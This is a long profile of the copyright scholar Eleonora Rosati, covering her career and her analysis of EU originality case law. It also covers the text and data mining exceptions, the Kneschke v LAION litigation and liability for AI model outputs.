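# Eleonora Rosati: career and work on copyright and artificial intelligence

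## How did Eleonora Rosati become a copyright scholar?

Eleonora Rosati is Professor of Intellectual Property Law at Stockholm University and an Italian-qualified lawyer who specialises in EU copyright law. People interested in AI read her work because companies train AI models on copies of books, pictures and recordings, and since 2018 she has written about when EU law allows such copying without the rightholders' permission.

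Eleonora Rosati first studied copyright at the University of Florence, where she took two law degrees. She wrote her dissertation for the first (2003–2006) on current problems in copyright, and for the second (2006–2008) on defences against takeover bids, a topic in company law. She returned to copyright at Cambridge, where she took an LLM, a one-year master's degree in law, in 2008–2009. According to her 2012 CV, she wrote her dissertation there on the "idea/expression dichotomy" under the copyright scholar Lionel Bently. The phrase refers to the distinction between ideas, which anyone may reuse, and the particular form an author gives them, which copyright protects. For example, anyone may write about two lovers from feuding families, but they may not copy another living writer's dialogue for them.

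Rosati also trained and then worked as a lawyer between 2008 and 2011 in the Milan office of Bird & Bird, an international law firm she rejoined in 2019. She drafted pleadings and contracts, and dealt with clients on copyright, trade marks, advertising and consumer law. In 2011 she joined the Florence Bar as an *avvocato* and interned in the firm's London office.

Rosati earned her doctorate at the European University Institute, a postgraduate institution in Florence, where Giovanni Sartor supervised her. Sources differ slightly on the dates and thesis title. Her Stockholm University staff profile, *Eleonora Rosati*, lists a PhD from 2009 to 2012 with a thesis titled "Originality in EU Copyright Law". In her 2012 CV, she gave that title to her dissertation for a research master's degree (2009–2010) and dated the start of her PhD to 2010. The Institute's record lists the thesis as *Judge-made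 EU copyright harmonisation: the case of originality* (2012), which she defended on 22 October that year. Bently sat on the examining board.

### The law behind the thesis

Copyright gives the author of a work a set of exclusive rights over it. The most important here is the reproduction right, the right to copy the work, in whole or in part, or to permit others to copy it. In the EU, this right comes from Article 2 of the 2001 directive on copyright in the information society (the InfoSoc Directive). It covers direct and indirect copies, temporary or permanent, in any form. Performers, record producers, film producers and broadcasters have their own reproduction rights under the same article. Lawyers call these related rights, and press publishers gained one in 2019.

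An exception is a rule that allows people to use protected material without permission, under stated conditions. For instance, the InfoSoc Directive has an exception for the temporary copies a computer makes while someone browses the web. Every exception in that directive must also pass the three-step test, which requires it to cover a special case, not conflict with normal exploitation of the work and not unreasonably harm the rightholder.

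An EU directive requires Member States to achieve a result, and each state writes the rules into its own law. Denmark, for example, implemented the InfoSoc Directive by amending its 1995 copyright act. When a national court is unsure what the EU text means, it can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. An Advocate General may first give the judges a non-binding opinion. The Court then interprets the EU rule, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts.

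The Court seldom departs from its earlier rulings, as Rosati explains in the thesis, although it has no formal system of binding precedent. Since a 1963 case called *Da Costa*, a national supreme court need not ask again what the Court has already answered. An answer to one Danish court can therefore change the law across the EU, and the whole thesis depends on this effect.

### Why originality?

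Copyright protects only original works, but European countries long disagreed about what counted as original. From 1916, English judges treated a work as original if its author had not copied it and had put in enough skill, labour and judgment. French and other continental lawyers looked for some trace of the author's personality.

The EU legislature left most of this alone. Its authority came from the need to keep the internal market working, so it tended to intervene where national differences got in the way of trade. By 2012 it had passed thirteen directives touching on copyright and related rights, but had set a standard of originality only for computer programs, databases and photographs, which had to be "the author's own intellectual creation". Each country kept its own rule for novels, songs and films. In 2004 staff at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, found no convincing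 evidence that this caused trouble and concluded that legislation was unnecessary.

Rosati asked how the Court of Justice came to do it anyway. Her answer starts with the court's 2009 decision in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening*.

### Eleven words from a Danish newspaper

Infopaq sold press summaries. It cut the spines off Danish newspapers and magazines and scanned the pages. Software turned each page image into text, deleted the image and searched the text for words that matched a client's interests. At every hit it stored the search word together with the five words on either side, and noted how far into the text the hit came. Then it deleted the text file and printed a cover sheet. The judges included a sample in their ruling, a hit for the company name TDC at 73% of the way through: "a forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC which is expected to be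 bought". (The English translation needs fourteen words for the eleven-word extract.)

The association of Danish daily newspaper publishers found out about the copying in 2005 and told Infopaq that it needed permission. Infopaq asked a court to declare that it did not, lost, and appealed to the Danish Supreme Court, which sent thirteen questions to the European Court of Justice. Both sides agreed that a person could read the papers and write summaries without permission, but they disagreed about whether Infopaq needed permission for the copies it made in the process.

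Did storing and printing eleven words count as reproduction "in part"? The directive contained no definition. Austria argued that each Member State should supply its own; the Court refused, because an EU term normally needs one meaning throughout the Union. Rosati breaks down what followed into three steps:

1. Article 2 gives authors control over copies of their "works", so the right exists only where there is a work.
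2. To find out what a work is, the Court turned to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and inferred from its general scheme that works are intellectual creations.
3. For the threshold it took the formula from the rules on software, databases and photographs, and held that the InfoSoc Directive rested on the same principle.

A test written for three special cases had become the test for everything within the reproduction right.

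The Court then applied this test to parts of works. The directive doesn't treat a part differently from the whole, so a part is protected if it expresses its author's own intellectual creation. Single words never do, but authors create by choosing, ordering and combining words, so even part of a sentence might. The Court left the Danish court to decide whether these eleven words did. The judges also worried that a system that takes eleven words at every hit, for several search words at once, could reconstruct long stretches of an article. Rosati has since applied the same test to the outputs of AI systems.

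Infopaq's fallback argument relied on the exception for temporary copies, which has five mandatory conditions. The copy must be temporary, be transient or incidental, be an integral and essential part of a technological process, have no purpose other than to enable a network transmission or a lawful use, and have no economic significance of its own. The Court, which reads exceptions strictly, thought that the image and text files might qualify if the computer deleted them automatically. The printout did not qualify, because it would last until somebody destroyed it. Infopaq therefore needed permission if the extracts were original. The Danish Supreme Court ended the dispute only after eight years, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Denmark* (2013).

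### Her reading and its critics

Rosati thought that no policy paper or legislation had ever changed EU copyright so abruptly. She argued this first in an article, *Originality in a Work, or a Work of Originality* (2011), and then in a thesis chapter of the same name.

Rosati fairly reports other lawyers' doubts. Isabella Alexander pointed out that the Berne Convention only sets minimum standards and leaves countries free to protect less creative works, which makes it a weak basis for the second step. Stephen Vousden suspected that the test of choice, sequence and combination came from German law rather than from any treaty. Thomas Hoppner objected more fundamentally that the Court had decided only what counts as copying a work, not what deserves protection. If he is right, *Infopaq* harmonised much less than Rosati believed.

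She replied by pointing to the Court's later rulings. It applied the same standard in a software case in 2010. In *Murphy*, about football broadcasts, it asked for "creative freedom", and in *Painer*, about a portrait photograph, for a "personal touch". In *Football Dataco*, about fixture lists, it asked for "free and creative choices" and ruled that labour and skill were not enough. This seems to me to settle all or most of the matter, because a court that had only meant to define copying would be unlikely to keep refining a standard of originality for three years.

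The change was likely to affect Britain most. In *Meltwater*, a case about another media monitoring service, the English High Court held in 2010 that originality had replaced quantity as the test for a copied extract. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2011 but said that "original" still meant only that a work originated with its author. Rosati disagreed and expected works with little creativity to lose protection. She also argued that Britain's closed list of protectable categories no longer fitted EU law. Her example was the Star Wars stormtrooper helmet. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered whether the helmet was a "sculpture", but an approach based on originality might have produced a different result.

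Rosati chose from the start not to address in her thesis whether harmonisation by the Court of Justice was legitimate, although she remarks in passing that it amounted to lawmaking, adding "worryingly" in brackets.

### The two monographs

Rosati published an extended and updated version of the thesis as *Originality in EU Copyright* (2013). Its most useful reviewer was Sir Richard Arnold, then a High Court judge in London who had himself referred questions to Luxembourg. Arnold (2014), in *Harmonization by degrees*, called the book a valuable contribution and accepted its broad picture of the case law. (The review appeared in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*, where Rosati was deputy editor.)

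But he thought she overstated the importance of originality. In his view, the kinds of thing copyright can protect matter more, and the scope of the rights and exceptions matters even more. He doubted that the higher threshold for originality would change the outcome of many British cases, except those about pure information such as fixture lists. English and French courts, for example, had reached the same result in parallel cases over editions of baroque music. He also suggested that the Court might have raised the threshold for originality but lowered it for infringement, since copying even a small original fragment was now enough.

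Arnold also thought she had misjudged a decision about a picture of a red London bus, misled by the judge's use of "photograph" for a heavily manipulated digital artwork. He found her criticism of the stormtrooper ruling more persuasive. His last complaint was about leftovers from the PhD, such as a chronological table of cases, though the thesis lists its cases alphabetically.

The publisher's page for *Originality in EU Copyright* includes extracts from other reviews. In one, Philip Leith doubts that originality is copyright's most central problem. In another, Irini Stamatoudi strongly recommends the book but suggests that it could have said more about the actual role of the Court, the question Rosati had set aside.

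*Copyright and the Court of Justice of the European Union*, which Oxford University Press released in February 2019, widened her focus from one concept to the Court's copyright rulings as a whole, over two decades from 1998. She aimed to "tidy up" the case law and give a sense of its direction, according to the University of Southampton's *New monograph by Dr Eleonora Rosati* (2018). Besides reading the rulings, she used counts to study which national courts sent questions, which governments intervened, which standards the judges relied on and how they used those standards together.

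Hayleigh Bosher summarised Rosati's findings in The 1709 Blog's *Book Review* (2019). The Court tended to agree with its Advocate General when the opinion favoured copyright holders. It interpreted exclusive rights broadly and exceptions narrowly, guided more by a high level of protection for authors than by harmonisation for its own sake. Rosati also examined whether the Court had exceeded its powers as an interpreter of the law. Bosher, writing for a blog whose team had included Rosati, found the argument convincing and offered no real criticism.

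The second edition of *Copyright and the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Rosati, 2023) came out in October 2023 and has 512 pages, up from 273. It covers Britain's completed departure from the EU and the 2019 directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market. The requirements for protection, the subject of her doctorate, now have their own chapter. The chapter on exceptions is subtitled "From 'Derogations' to 'User Rights'", which suggests how far the vocabulary had moved since the judges in *Infopaq* treated an exception as a departure from the rule. A bookseller's page for the second edition carries an extract from a review in the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice*, which Rosati by then edited. The reviewer called the book an impressive synthesis but added that readers who knew her earlier writing would recognise much of it.

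## What posts does she hold, and what does she do in them?

Rosati is a full professor at Stockholm. She also edits a law journal, writes for the intellectual property (IP) blog The IPKat, and advises clients at Bird & Bird. These jobs overlap a good deal, and some of the same people are involved in several of them. She published the first edition of her book on the Court of Justice while teaching at Southampton, and the second as a full professor at Stockholm.

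### From Southampton to Stockholm

After her doctorate, Rosati went back to Cambridge to do research. The IPKat's *Happy New Year* (2012) announced the move.

Her next post was at Southampton Law School, where she probably arrived in 2014. She was still a lecturer in January 2017, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton Law School academic publishes article in GRUR International* (2017), and was promoted to associate professor between then and November 2018. However, in 2018 the trade magazine *Managing Intellectual Property* described her as an associate professor there since 2014, and the law school repeated this in the University of Southampton's *Dr Eleonora Rosati included in Managing Intellectual Property...* (2018).

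Her article in that second notice, subtitled "when less (harmonization) is more?", dealt with injunctions against intermediaries, such as court orders that make internet providers block a website. In November 2018 she became director of iCLIC and ILAWS, Southampton's research centres for internet law (University of Southampton, *Dr Eleonora Rosati is the new Director of iCLIC/ILAWS*, 2018). ILAWS dates from 2006, and its lawyers work with colleagues in fields such as cyber security and psychology.

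Rosati moved to Sweden in 2019 or 2020, where she started as a tenured associate professor at Stockholm University, according to an older biography in the legal directory IP Stars. She was a full professor by August 2022.

Rosati also directed the Institute for Intellectual Property and Market Law (IFIM) at Stockholm University from 2020 to 2023, according to EDHEC, a French business school where she lectures. Stockholm University's *IPKat Copyright Book of the Year 2023 award to Eleonora Rosati* (2024) calls her the "former Director". Several undated biographies still give her the old title, including one on the website of the Católica law school in Lisbon. The Copyright Society, an American association, has one biography with the title and a later one without it.

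The institute dates from 1956 and belongs to the university's Department of Law. It promotes research and teaching in IP and in market law, a Nordic subject that covers marketing and unfair competition. The director runs the institute with a board, which plans its activities and budget. The university president appoints the board's members for three years. Outside researchers may use the institute's specialist library, which has some books from the 19th century.

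Seminars are much of the institute's public activity. In Stockholm University's *New Chairman of the IFIM Board*, from September 2022, the incoming chair, Frantzeska Papadopoulou, said that the online seminars had drawn more than 1,000 participants from around the world over the previous two years, roughly Rosati's first two in charge. Rosati (2020) advertised a typical event on The IPKat in *IFIM Holiday Seminar*, for which she invited three people who had defended their doctoral theses that year. David Johansson spoke about damages in IP cases, Tito Rendas about how to make EU copyright exceptions flexible without making the law unpredictable, and Giulia Priora about copyright and theories of distributive justice. Papadopoulou, who also writes for The IPKat, commented on Johansson's talk, and Rosati commented on Priora's.

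Rosati now co-directs Stockholm University's LLM in European Intellectual Property Law, a master's degree of 60 credits, or one year of full-time study. According to her university profile, she runs three of its courses or options. The largest, Copyright and Transborder Litigation, accounts for a quarter of the credits. It is partly about which country's courts and laws apply when an infringement crosses borders, which is also one of her research interests. The two smaller ones cover fashion law and the protection of IP online and in virtual environments. She also supervises master's theses, which make up half the degree.

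Her visiting and associate posts include ones at EDHEC and Cambridge (both since 2014), the IP centre CEIPI in Strasbourg and the Glion Institute in Switzerland (both since 2019), Católica in Lisbon (since 2021) and Queen Mary in London (since 2024). Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Eleonora Rosati* also lists Trinity College Dublin.

### A journal for practitioners

In 2013 Rosati became deputy editor of the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law & Practice* (JIPLP), a monthly journal from Oxford University Press. She became an editor in 2015. Jeremy Phillips, who founded the journal in 2005 and had earlier co-founded The IPKat, retired in November 2015.

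Three members of the editorial board took over from him (JIPLP, 2015). Rosati was the copyright specialist, Stefano Barazza worked mainly on patents and trade marks, and Marius Schneider was a litigator with a long record in anti-counterfeiting. All three were still the editors in June 2026.

The journal is peer-reviewed but written for practitioners. JIPLP (2015) named IP lawyers, patent attorneys and trade mark attorneys as its main readers, followed by academics, judges and registry officials. The editors choose articles for their practical relevance and international interest. Besides long articles, they publish book reviews, advice on practice and, under the heading "Current Intelligence", short notes on new rulings. Part of their job is to make the text readable for this audience, and in JIPLP's *January editorial* (2016) the three editors promised to ask authors for clarifications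 and to make changes themselves. They also kept up a partnership with GRUR, a German IP association whose journal supplies some of the articles.

According to EconPapers' contents lists, one 2025 issue of the *Journal of Intellectual Property Law and Practice* contains a study of AI training data and transparency alongside pieces on Bolivian seeds and Chinese trade secrets. In the second issue of 2026, four of the seven pieces concern AI, including one on copyright under the EU's AI Act and one on AI-generated content in video games.

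Rosati also writes for the journal. In 2025 she published two short pieces in it on rulings by the Court of Justice, both continuing the subject of her thesis, how the Court makes copyright law uniform. One was about a ruling that allows national courts, in some disputes, to set aside a national law that implements the InfoSoc Directive incorrectly. The other was about *Kwantum*, a case over copies of a chair by the American designers Charles and Ray Eames. The Court held that an EU country may not refuse copyright to such a design merely because the country it comes from would not protect it in the same way. Rosati called the judgment "unavoidable" in her title.

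Another piece from 2025 is a 16-page round-up of fashion cases by Bird & Bird's IP team, with Rosati among its 27 named authors. The journal has also reviewed books by its own editor. This isn't unusual in a small field, and the reviews haven't always helped her, as Richard Arnold's showed. In 2015 the journal announced that her next article, written with Arnold, would be about whether the three-step test is addressed to national courts. These connections are still relevant when reading the journal's praise for her work.

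### The IPKat

Articles take months to write, review and print, so Rosati's note on *Kwantum* came out in the journal's April issue, about half a year after the ruling. Lawyers who want to know about a ruling sooner often read The IPKat, which covers judgments, decisions by patent and trade mark offices, legislation and new books.

The blog started in 2003 as "a humble teaching aid for law students", according to Bird & Bird's *IPKat's 15th Birthday*. By 2012 it had over 8,000 email subscribers and more than 1.2 million visits a year, up from about 820,000 the year before. The writers call themselves Kats. Permanent members are "PermaKats", and guests and interns join for six months at a time. Two fictional cats, the IPKat and Merpel, comment on the news and often disagree.

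Rosati wrote for the blog as a guest in 2012, and it announced her promotion to the regular team at the end of that year. She counts more than 1,000 posts since then, or more than one a week. In 2018, *Managing Intellectual Property* picked out some of her posts, including ones on who should pay when a court orders internet providers to block a website and on Article 13 of the proposed EU copyright directive, a fiercely contested rule on platforms' responsibility for what their users upload. It also mentioned a case about whether copyright can protect the taste of a cheese. The Court of Justice ruled that November that it can't, because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively enough.

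Her online post of 1 November 2024 shows how she presents difficult law to busy readers. In *Infringing AI*, Rosati (2024) starts with a prompt to an image generator for a screenshot of Joaquin Phoenix in the 2019 film *Joker*, and shows an output that looks very much like the film. She then asks when such a resemblance infringes somebody's rights, whether the company that developed the model is liable as well as the user, and who can rely on an exception. She answers under short headings, in a few paragraphs each at most, and links to the full study in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

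The study was her own and had just come out, so the post also announced it. She has used the blog to make announcements for the Stockholm institute too. She does this openly, but The IPKat mixes reporting, opinion and notices about its writers' work, and readers have to tell them apart. Readers can reply in the comments, but the team moderates them and bans personal attacks.

For the blog's twentieth birthday, Rosati and Hayleigh Bosher collected essays by its current and former contributors in *Developments and Directions in Intellectual Property Law* (2023). The book, which Oxford University Press lists at 752 pages, covers how copyright, patents, designs, image rights, the court system and contract drafting have changed since 2003. William Patry called it "an extraordinary collection of essays by extraordinary scholars" in a review for JIPLP, the journal Rosati edits.

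### Legal practice and fashion

The IPKat (2019) reported in January that Rosati had rejoined Bird & Bird as Of Counsel, a senior lawyer who is not a partner. She kept her academic posts. According to her Bird & Bird profile, she works on copyright and trade marks between Milan and London. The profile doesn't name her clients.

Before that she advised clients independently. By 2015 she was running e-LAWnora, a consultancy that advised creative and technology businesses on policy, according to the author's note for her 2019 book on BiggerBooks, a bookseller's site. 8 New Square, a group of London barristers who specialise in IP, then made her a "door tenant", meaning someone who works mainly elsewhere but has a formal link with the chambers (8 New Square, 2016). She was still a door tenant in November 2018, shortly before she returned to Bird & Bird.

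Rosati also works on fashion law. She co-founded Fashion Law London in 2019 as a platform for discussing the industry's legal problems, and in 2025 she and Irene Calboli published *The Handbook of Fashion Law* with Oxford University Press. That year she also wrote the editorial for a JIPLP issue devoted mostly to fashion law, with articles on design piracy in Britain and on using blockchain records to detect counterfeits. The trade publication *World Intellectual Property Review*, which lists her under both Bird & Bird and Stockholm University, puts fashion law first among her achievements and mentions AI only in a list of other topics.

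### Advice to public bodies, and who funds her research

Governments and international organisations also ask Rosati for advice. She has written briefings and reports for the European Parliament, the EU Intellectual Property Office, which registers EU trade marks and designs, and the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency. A 2018 briefing for the Parliament led to her work on AI. She has also attended hearings at the European Commission and the European Audiovisual Observatory. On her Stockholm profile, she calls herself an "independent commentator" in policy debates.

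Some of this advice has been less formal. In 2016 she spoke at an internal European Parliament workshop about how academics viewed the Commission's proposal for a new copyright directive, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton Law School Intellectual Property academic speaks at European Parliament workshop* (2016). Julia Reda, a Pirate Party politician and one of the proposal's best-known opponents, organised the workshop.

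Rosati was on *Managing Intellectual Property*'s 2018 list of the fifty most influential people in IP. She also received a prize from Adepi, a Spanish association that defends IP rights, according to Stockholm University's *Adepi Award 2022 to Eleonora Rosati* (2022). The IPKat, whose team includes Rosati, has twice named a book of hers the year's best on copyright, for 2021 and 2023, choosing from its readers' nominations.

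Her list of research funders says more about her position than the prizes do, because it includes organisations that often oppose one another over copyright:

- **IFPI**, the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, represents record companies.
- **SIAE**, the Italian society of authors and publishers, collects royalties for its members.
- **Facebook** hosts what its users upload, and has to deal with the consequences when they upload other people's work.
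- **Wikimedia**, the movement behind Wikipedia, depends on free licences and on exceptions to copyright.
- **Audible Magic** sells software that recognises music and video in uploads. It can gain customers when the law makes platforms check what their users post.

The five funders listed on Rosati's profile are varied enough that it would be hard to dismiss her as a spokesperson for one industry. But the list has no amounts, dates or project titles, and one funder may have paid far more than the others. To judge the independence of any one study, readers need to know who paid for it, especially since industry bodies have commissioned some of her AI studies.

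## How did she come to write about AI?

Rosati came to write about AI through text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. She briefed the European Parliament on it in early 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022) recall in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions* that mining then attracted far less attention than other parts of the EU's copyright reform.

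Her interest was already evident in September 2016, when she chaired the copyright session of a workshop at Southampton soon after the European Commission had proposed the reform. Thorburn, Stalla-Bourdillon and Rosati (2016), in *iCLIC Data Mining & Data Sharing workshop*, recorded a lively disagreement. The Pirate Party politician Julia Reda asked why anyone should need an exception to extract facts, which copyright doesn't protect. Carlo Scollo Lavizzari, a lawyer for scientific publishers, also thought the exception unnecessary, but from the opposite side of the debate. Rosati asked Trevor Callaghan of Google DeepMind what mining could do. He replied that people had far more data than they could analyse unaided, and named medicine as one of the fields with most to gain.

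### Why mining needs copies

Unlike a person reading a printed article, a computer has to copy a text into memory to analyse it, and miners usually store a cleaned-up version as well. Infopaq's scans were copies of this kind. The reproduction right can apply to them even if nobody reads them and the miner only wants facts. EU law also gives database makers a separate right to stop others extracting their databases' contents, even if those contents aren't original. The exception for temporary copies doesn't help miners much, because they often keep their copies to check the results.

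Margoni and Kretschmer think nobody should need an exception to extract information from protected works. They object that the EU defined text and data mining so broadly that most machine learning now depends on an exception or a licence. Developers might then train on older, cheaper and more biased data, or import models trained abroad. Rosati acknowledges the view that copyright doesn't cover mining at all, but in her work since 2018 she has assumed that it can.

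### The 2018 briefing

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee held a workshop on mining on 22 February 2018. According to the European Parliament (2018), Rosati's task was to explain the process to a "non-IT affiliated audience", while Christophe Geiger of Strasbourg University dealt with the law. Her written briefing, the European Parliament's *The Exception for Text and Data Mining (TDM) in the Proposed Directive* (2018), therefore has the subtitle "Technical Aspects". In it she divided mining into three steps:

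1. The miner gets access to the content, either freely or under a licence.
2. The miner extracts or copies it, if necessary.
3. The miner prepares the material and analyses it to discover something new.

The legal trouble comes mainly at the second step. For example, a laboratory that subscribes to a journal can read every article, but may still infringe copyright by copying them all for analysis. Rosati thought this uncertainty could hold back mining in Europe. In the United States, miners might be able to rely on fair use, a flexible defence to infringement. Britain introduced an exception for non-commercial research in 2014.

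The Commission had proposed a mandatory exception, but only for research organisations such as universities and non-profit institutes. These organisations could mine for commercial purposes and work with companies, as long as no company had decisive influence over them. Rosati welcomed the proposal but recommended that the exception should not be "unduly narrow", because businesses also innovate.

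She gave fuller reasons that June in a journal editorial, *An EU text and data mining exception for the few* (Rosati, 2018). She pointed out that the Commission itself had described mining as still new to universities and research institutes, so the exception would miss many of the people who did it. Licences had not solved the problem either. The British government had found in 2012 that some projects needed permission from a large number of publishers, which could be an "insurmountable obstacle". Rosati also argued that mining doesn't compete with existing works, because miners copy only to reach ideas, data and facts, and do not reuse an author's expression. She concluded that the EU should not limit who could benefit from the exception.

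The last argument starts from the same point as Reda's, although Rosati used it to support a wide exception rather than to argue that none was needed. It works well for software that looks for links between diseases in medical papers, but less well for a system that writes articles or makes pictures. The editorial doesn't mention AI.

### From mining to AI creativity

Rosati connected text and data mining with AI in September 2019, five months after the EU adopted the directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive) and three years before the release of Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image generators. In *Copyright as an Obstacle or an Enabler?*, Rosati (2019) explained that developers can use mining to train AI, including AI for creative work. She wrote that copyright might restrict developers even if they used the copies they made only internally and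 only to help create something new.

By then the directive contained two mandatory exceptions for text and data mining, one of which businesses could use. But Rosati concluded that copyright might continue to restrict mining significantly in Europe.

### Articles 3 and 4

Her book *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2021) is an article-by-article commentary on the new directive. In November 2026, an Advocate General cited both the book and the 2018 briefing, according to Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026).

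Every Member State had to write both exceptions into its own law. They differ mainly in who may use them and whether a rightholder can object:

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
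| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes |
| Keeping copies | For research, including to verify results | For as long as the mining requires |

Lawful access means the miner must already be entitled to see the content, for instance through a subscription or because the owner has put it online for everyone. Margoni and Kretschmer consider this condition hard to apply in practice. Both exceptions must also pass the three-step test. They let miners copy and extract content, but not pass the copies on to others.

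Rightholders opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving their rights in an appropriate way. For content on the public internet, this means a machine-readable form. Courts have disagreed about what qualifies. In 2024, courts in Amsterdam and Hungary suggested robots.txt, a file of instructions for the automated programs (crawlers) that visit a website. A court in Hamburg thought that ordinary language might be enough.

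In *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training Done for “Research” and “Learning”*, Rosati (2025) warns against treating the lack of a reservation of rights as general permission, because the developer must still meet all the other conditions. She also thinks the developer should have to prove that there was no valid reservation, whereas the Amsterdam court expected the rightholder to prove that its reservation was good enough.

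Article 4 was a late addition with no equivalent in the Commission's 2016 proposal. In an IPKat post from early 2023, Rosati traced it to the Council, where the governments of the Member States negotiate. Margoni and Kretschmer trace it more precisely to a proposal by the Dutch delegation. In April 2018 the Council of the EU (2018) listed an optional mining exception, then called Article 3a, among the main unresolved issues. The drafters wanted to give businesses legal certainty without ruining the market for licences, so they let rightholders opt out. The exception became mandatory in the final negotiations.

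In her 2025 account, Rosati says that the Parliament's text, unlike the Council's, had no such exception. This appears to be a mistake, because IFLA's *The European Parliament’s position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018), a summary for libraries, describes an optional Article 3a in the text that the Parliament agreed that September. But the Council had been discussing the idea since at least the spring, so her main point about its origin still holds.

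Businesses thus got much of what Rosati had recommended for them in 2018, along with an opt-out her editorial hadn't proposed. In her accounts of this history, she credits the Council and doesn't claim that her briefing had any influence.

### The LAION case

LAION, a German non-profit association, built a free dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and text for training AI. It downloaded pictures and used software to compare each one with its description. One picture, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from a stock photo agency's website. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms, written in ordinary language, banned the use of "automated programs" to download content. Kneschke sued LAION for copying his picture.

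The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim on 27 September 2024, in what was probably Europe's first judgment on the new exceptions. It held that LAION had copied the photograph for scientific research and could rely on the German version of Article 3. According to Techdirt's *German Court*, the judges noted that LAION gave the dataset away, and they saw no evidence that a company controlled the association. Companies' use of the dataset did not make LAION's work commercial.

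The judges did not have to decide whether Article 4 also applied, but they commented on it anyway. Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* reports that they refused to exclude AI training from the exception merely because the legislators might not have foreseen it. However, Pesch (2025) stresses in *The case of LAION* that the case was only about preparing a dataset. Nobody had asked the court to rule on training a model.

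Rosati responded on 7 November with an editorial, *Is text and data mining synonymous with AI training?* (2024). She called the court's analysis "incomplete". After the mining, LAION had released the dataset for anyone to use for any purpose, including commercial AI training, and she argued that the research exception did not cover this. She suspected the court overlooked the point because of how Kneschke pleaded his case, and warned the ruling might be a poor guide for other courts.

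In 2025 she added that the judges had confused mining with training and had barely examined what counts as a research organisation. She was concerned that AI companies could get around opt-outs by working with research bodies, since rightholders cannot opt out of Article 3.

Rosati is right that the exceptions cover copying but not distribution. But LAION published links to the pictures, with their descriptions, rather than the pictures themselves, so it is less clear that it needed an exception to publish them. It is harder to decide whether copying still counts as scientific research if anyone, including a company, may use the results to build a product.

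On 10 December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION again on appeal, as Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* explains. The judges treated both the creation and the publication of the dataset as research. Companies could also use the dataset, but only because LAION had made it available to everyone.

They also held that LAION could rely on Article 4. The agency's ban was not a valid reservation, because software could not have identified and understood it in 2021, when LAION made its copy, and because the ban did not expressly mention text and data mining.

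The court did not fully answer the question in Rosati's title. It saw no reason to exclude AI training from the mining rules in general. But matching pictures with descriptions already counted as mining, so the case didn't depend on whether the later training of generative models did too, according to CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*.

Kneschke's case then went to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which heard it on 3 September 2026. A few days later, Preiss (2026) reported in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the judges seemed ready to refer questions to the Court of Justice. The judges are due to announce their decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). If they refer questions, the Court of Justice's answers could settle the meaning of Articles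 3 and 4 for the whole EU, much as *Infopaq* did for originality.

### Did she change her mind?

In 2018 Rosati wanted legislators to write a wider exception, and in 2024 she wanted judges not to stretch the exceptions that legislators had written. These positions are compatible, because the first is about what the law should allow and the second is about what it already allows. She consistently treated the copying involved in mining as something that may need permission or an exception, and as early as 2019 she doubted that the new exceptions would remove all the restrictions. She did not withdraw her earlier advice in the 2024 editorial, so it would go too far to say she had changed her mind.

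In 2018 and 2019 she worried mostly that copyright might prevent text and data miners from doing useful work. By 2024 her emphasis had shifted, and she worried that a court had allowed an AI dataset too readily. The title of a later IPKat post, *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), emphasizes the limits of the exceptions.

In 2018, Rosati could say that text and data miners extracted facts, not the author's expression. The technology then changed, and this was harder to say of the AI-generated *Joker* image in her November 2024 IPKat post.

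## What does she argue about AI now, and who disagrees?

Rosati now makes two main arguments about AI. The first is that the exceptions for text and data mining do not cover a model's outputs, such as the *Joker* image, so the company behind the model may be liable along with the user. The second is that developers generally need licences for training. That argument has met more opposition.

### When a model repeats a song

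Rosati set out the first argument in the study behind her *Joker* post, which came out online in 2024 and in print in 2025. She starts from research showing that large models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them almost exactly when given the right prompt.

In her example, a developer trains a model on the songs of an Italian singer-songwriter. Nobody has opted out, and the developer meets every other condition of Italy's version of Article 4. A user then gets the model to reproduce part of a song. Rosati says the exception does not cover this new copy, even though the training was lawful, because it covered only the copies the developer made for mining.

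The test for whether the new copy infringes depends on whose right is at stake. For the songwriter's right, Rosati applies the *Infopaq* test, under which the copied part must be original. A record company's right protects investment, so a much less creative fragment may be enough. The Court of Justice has suggested that a sample from a recording must at least be recognisable to the ear. Rosati opposes making this a general test, because an ordinary listener and a musicologist recognise different things. The claimant must also prove that the output derives from the earlier work, since copyright doesn't prevent independent creation.

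The user who typed the prompt is the obvious defendant, but Rosati relies on cases about internet platforms to argue that the AI company may be liable too. The Court of Justice has held that a platform operator may be directly liable for what its users share if it plays an indispensable role and intervenes deliberately. In a case about YouTube, the Court also considered whether the operator had taken the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent business. Rosati infers that a diligent AI provider would block certain names and phrases in prompts. Terms of service that forbid infringement would not be enough, because the Court treated them as only one factor.

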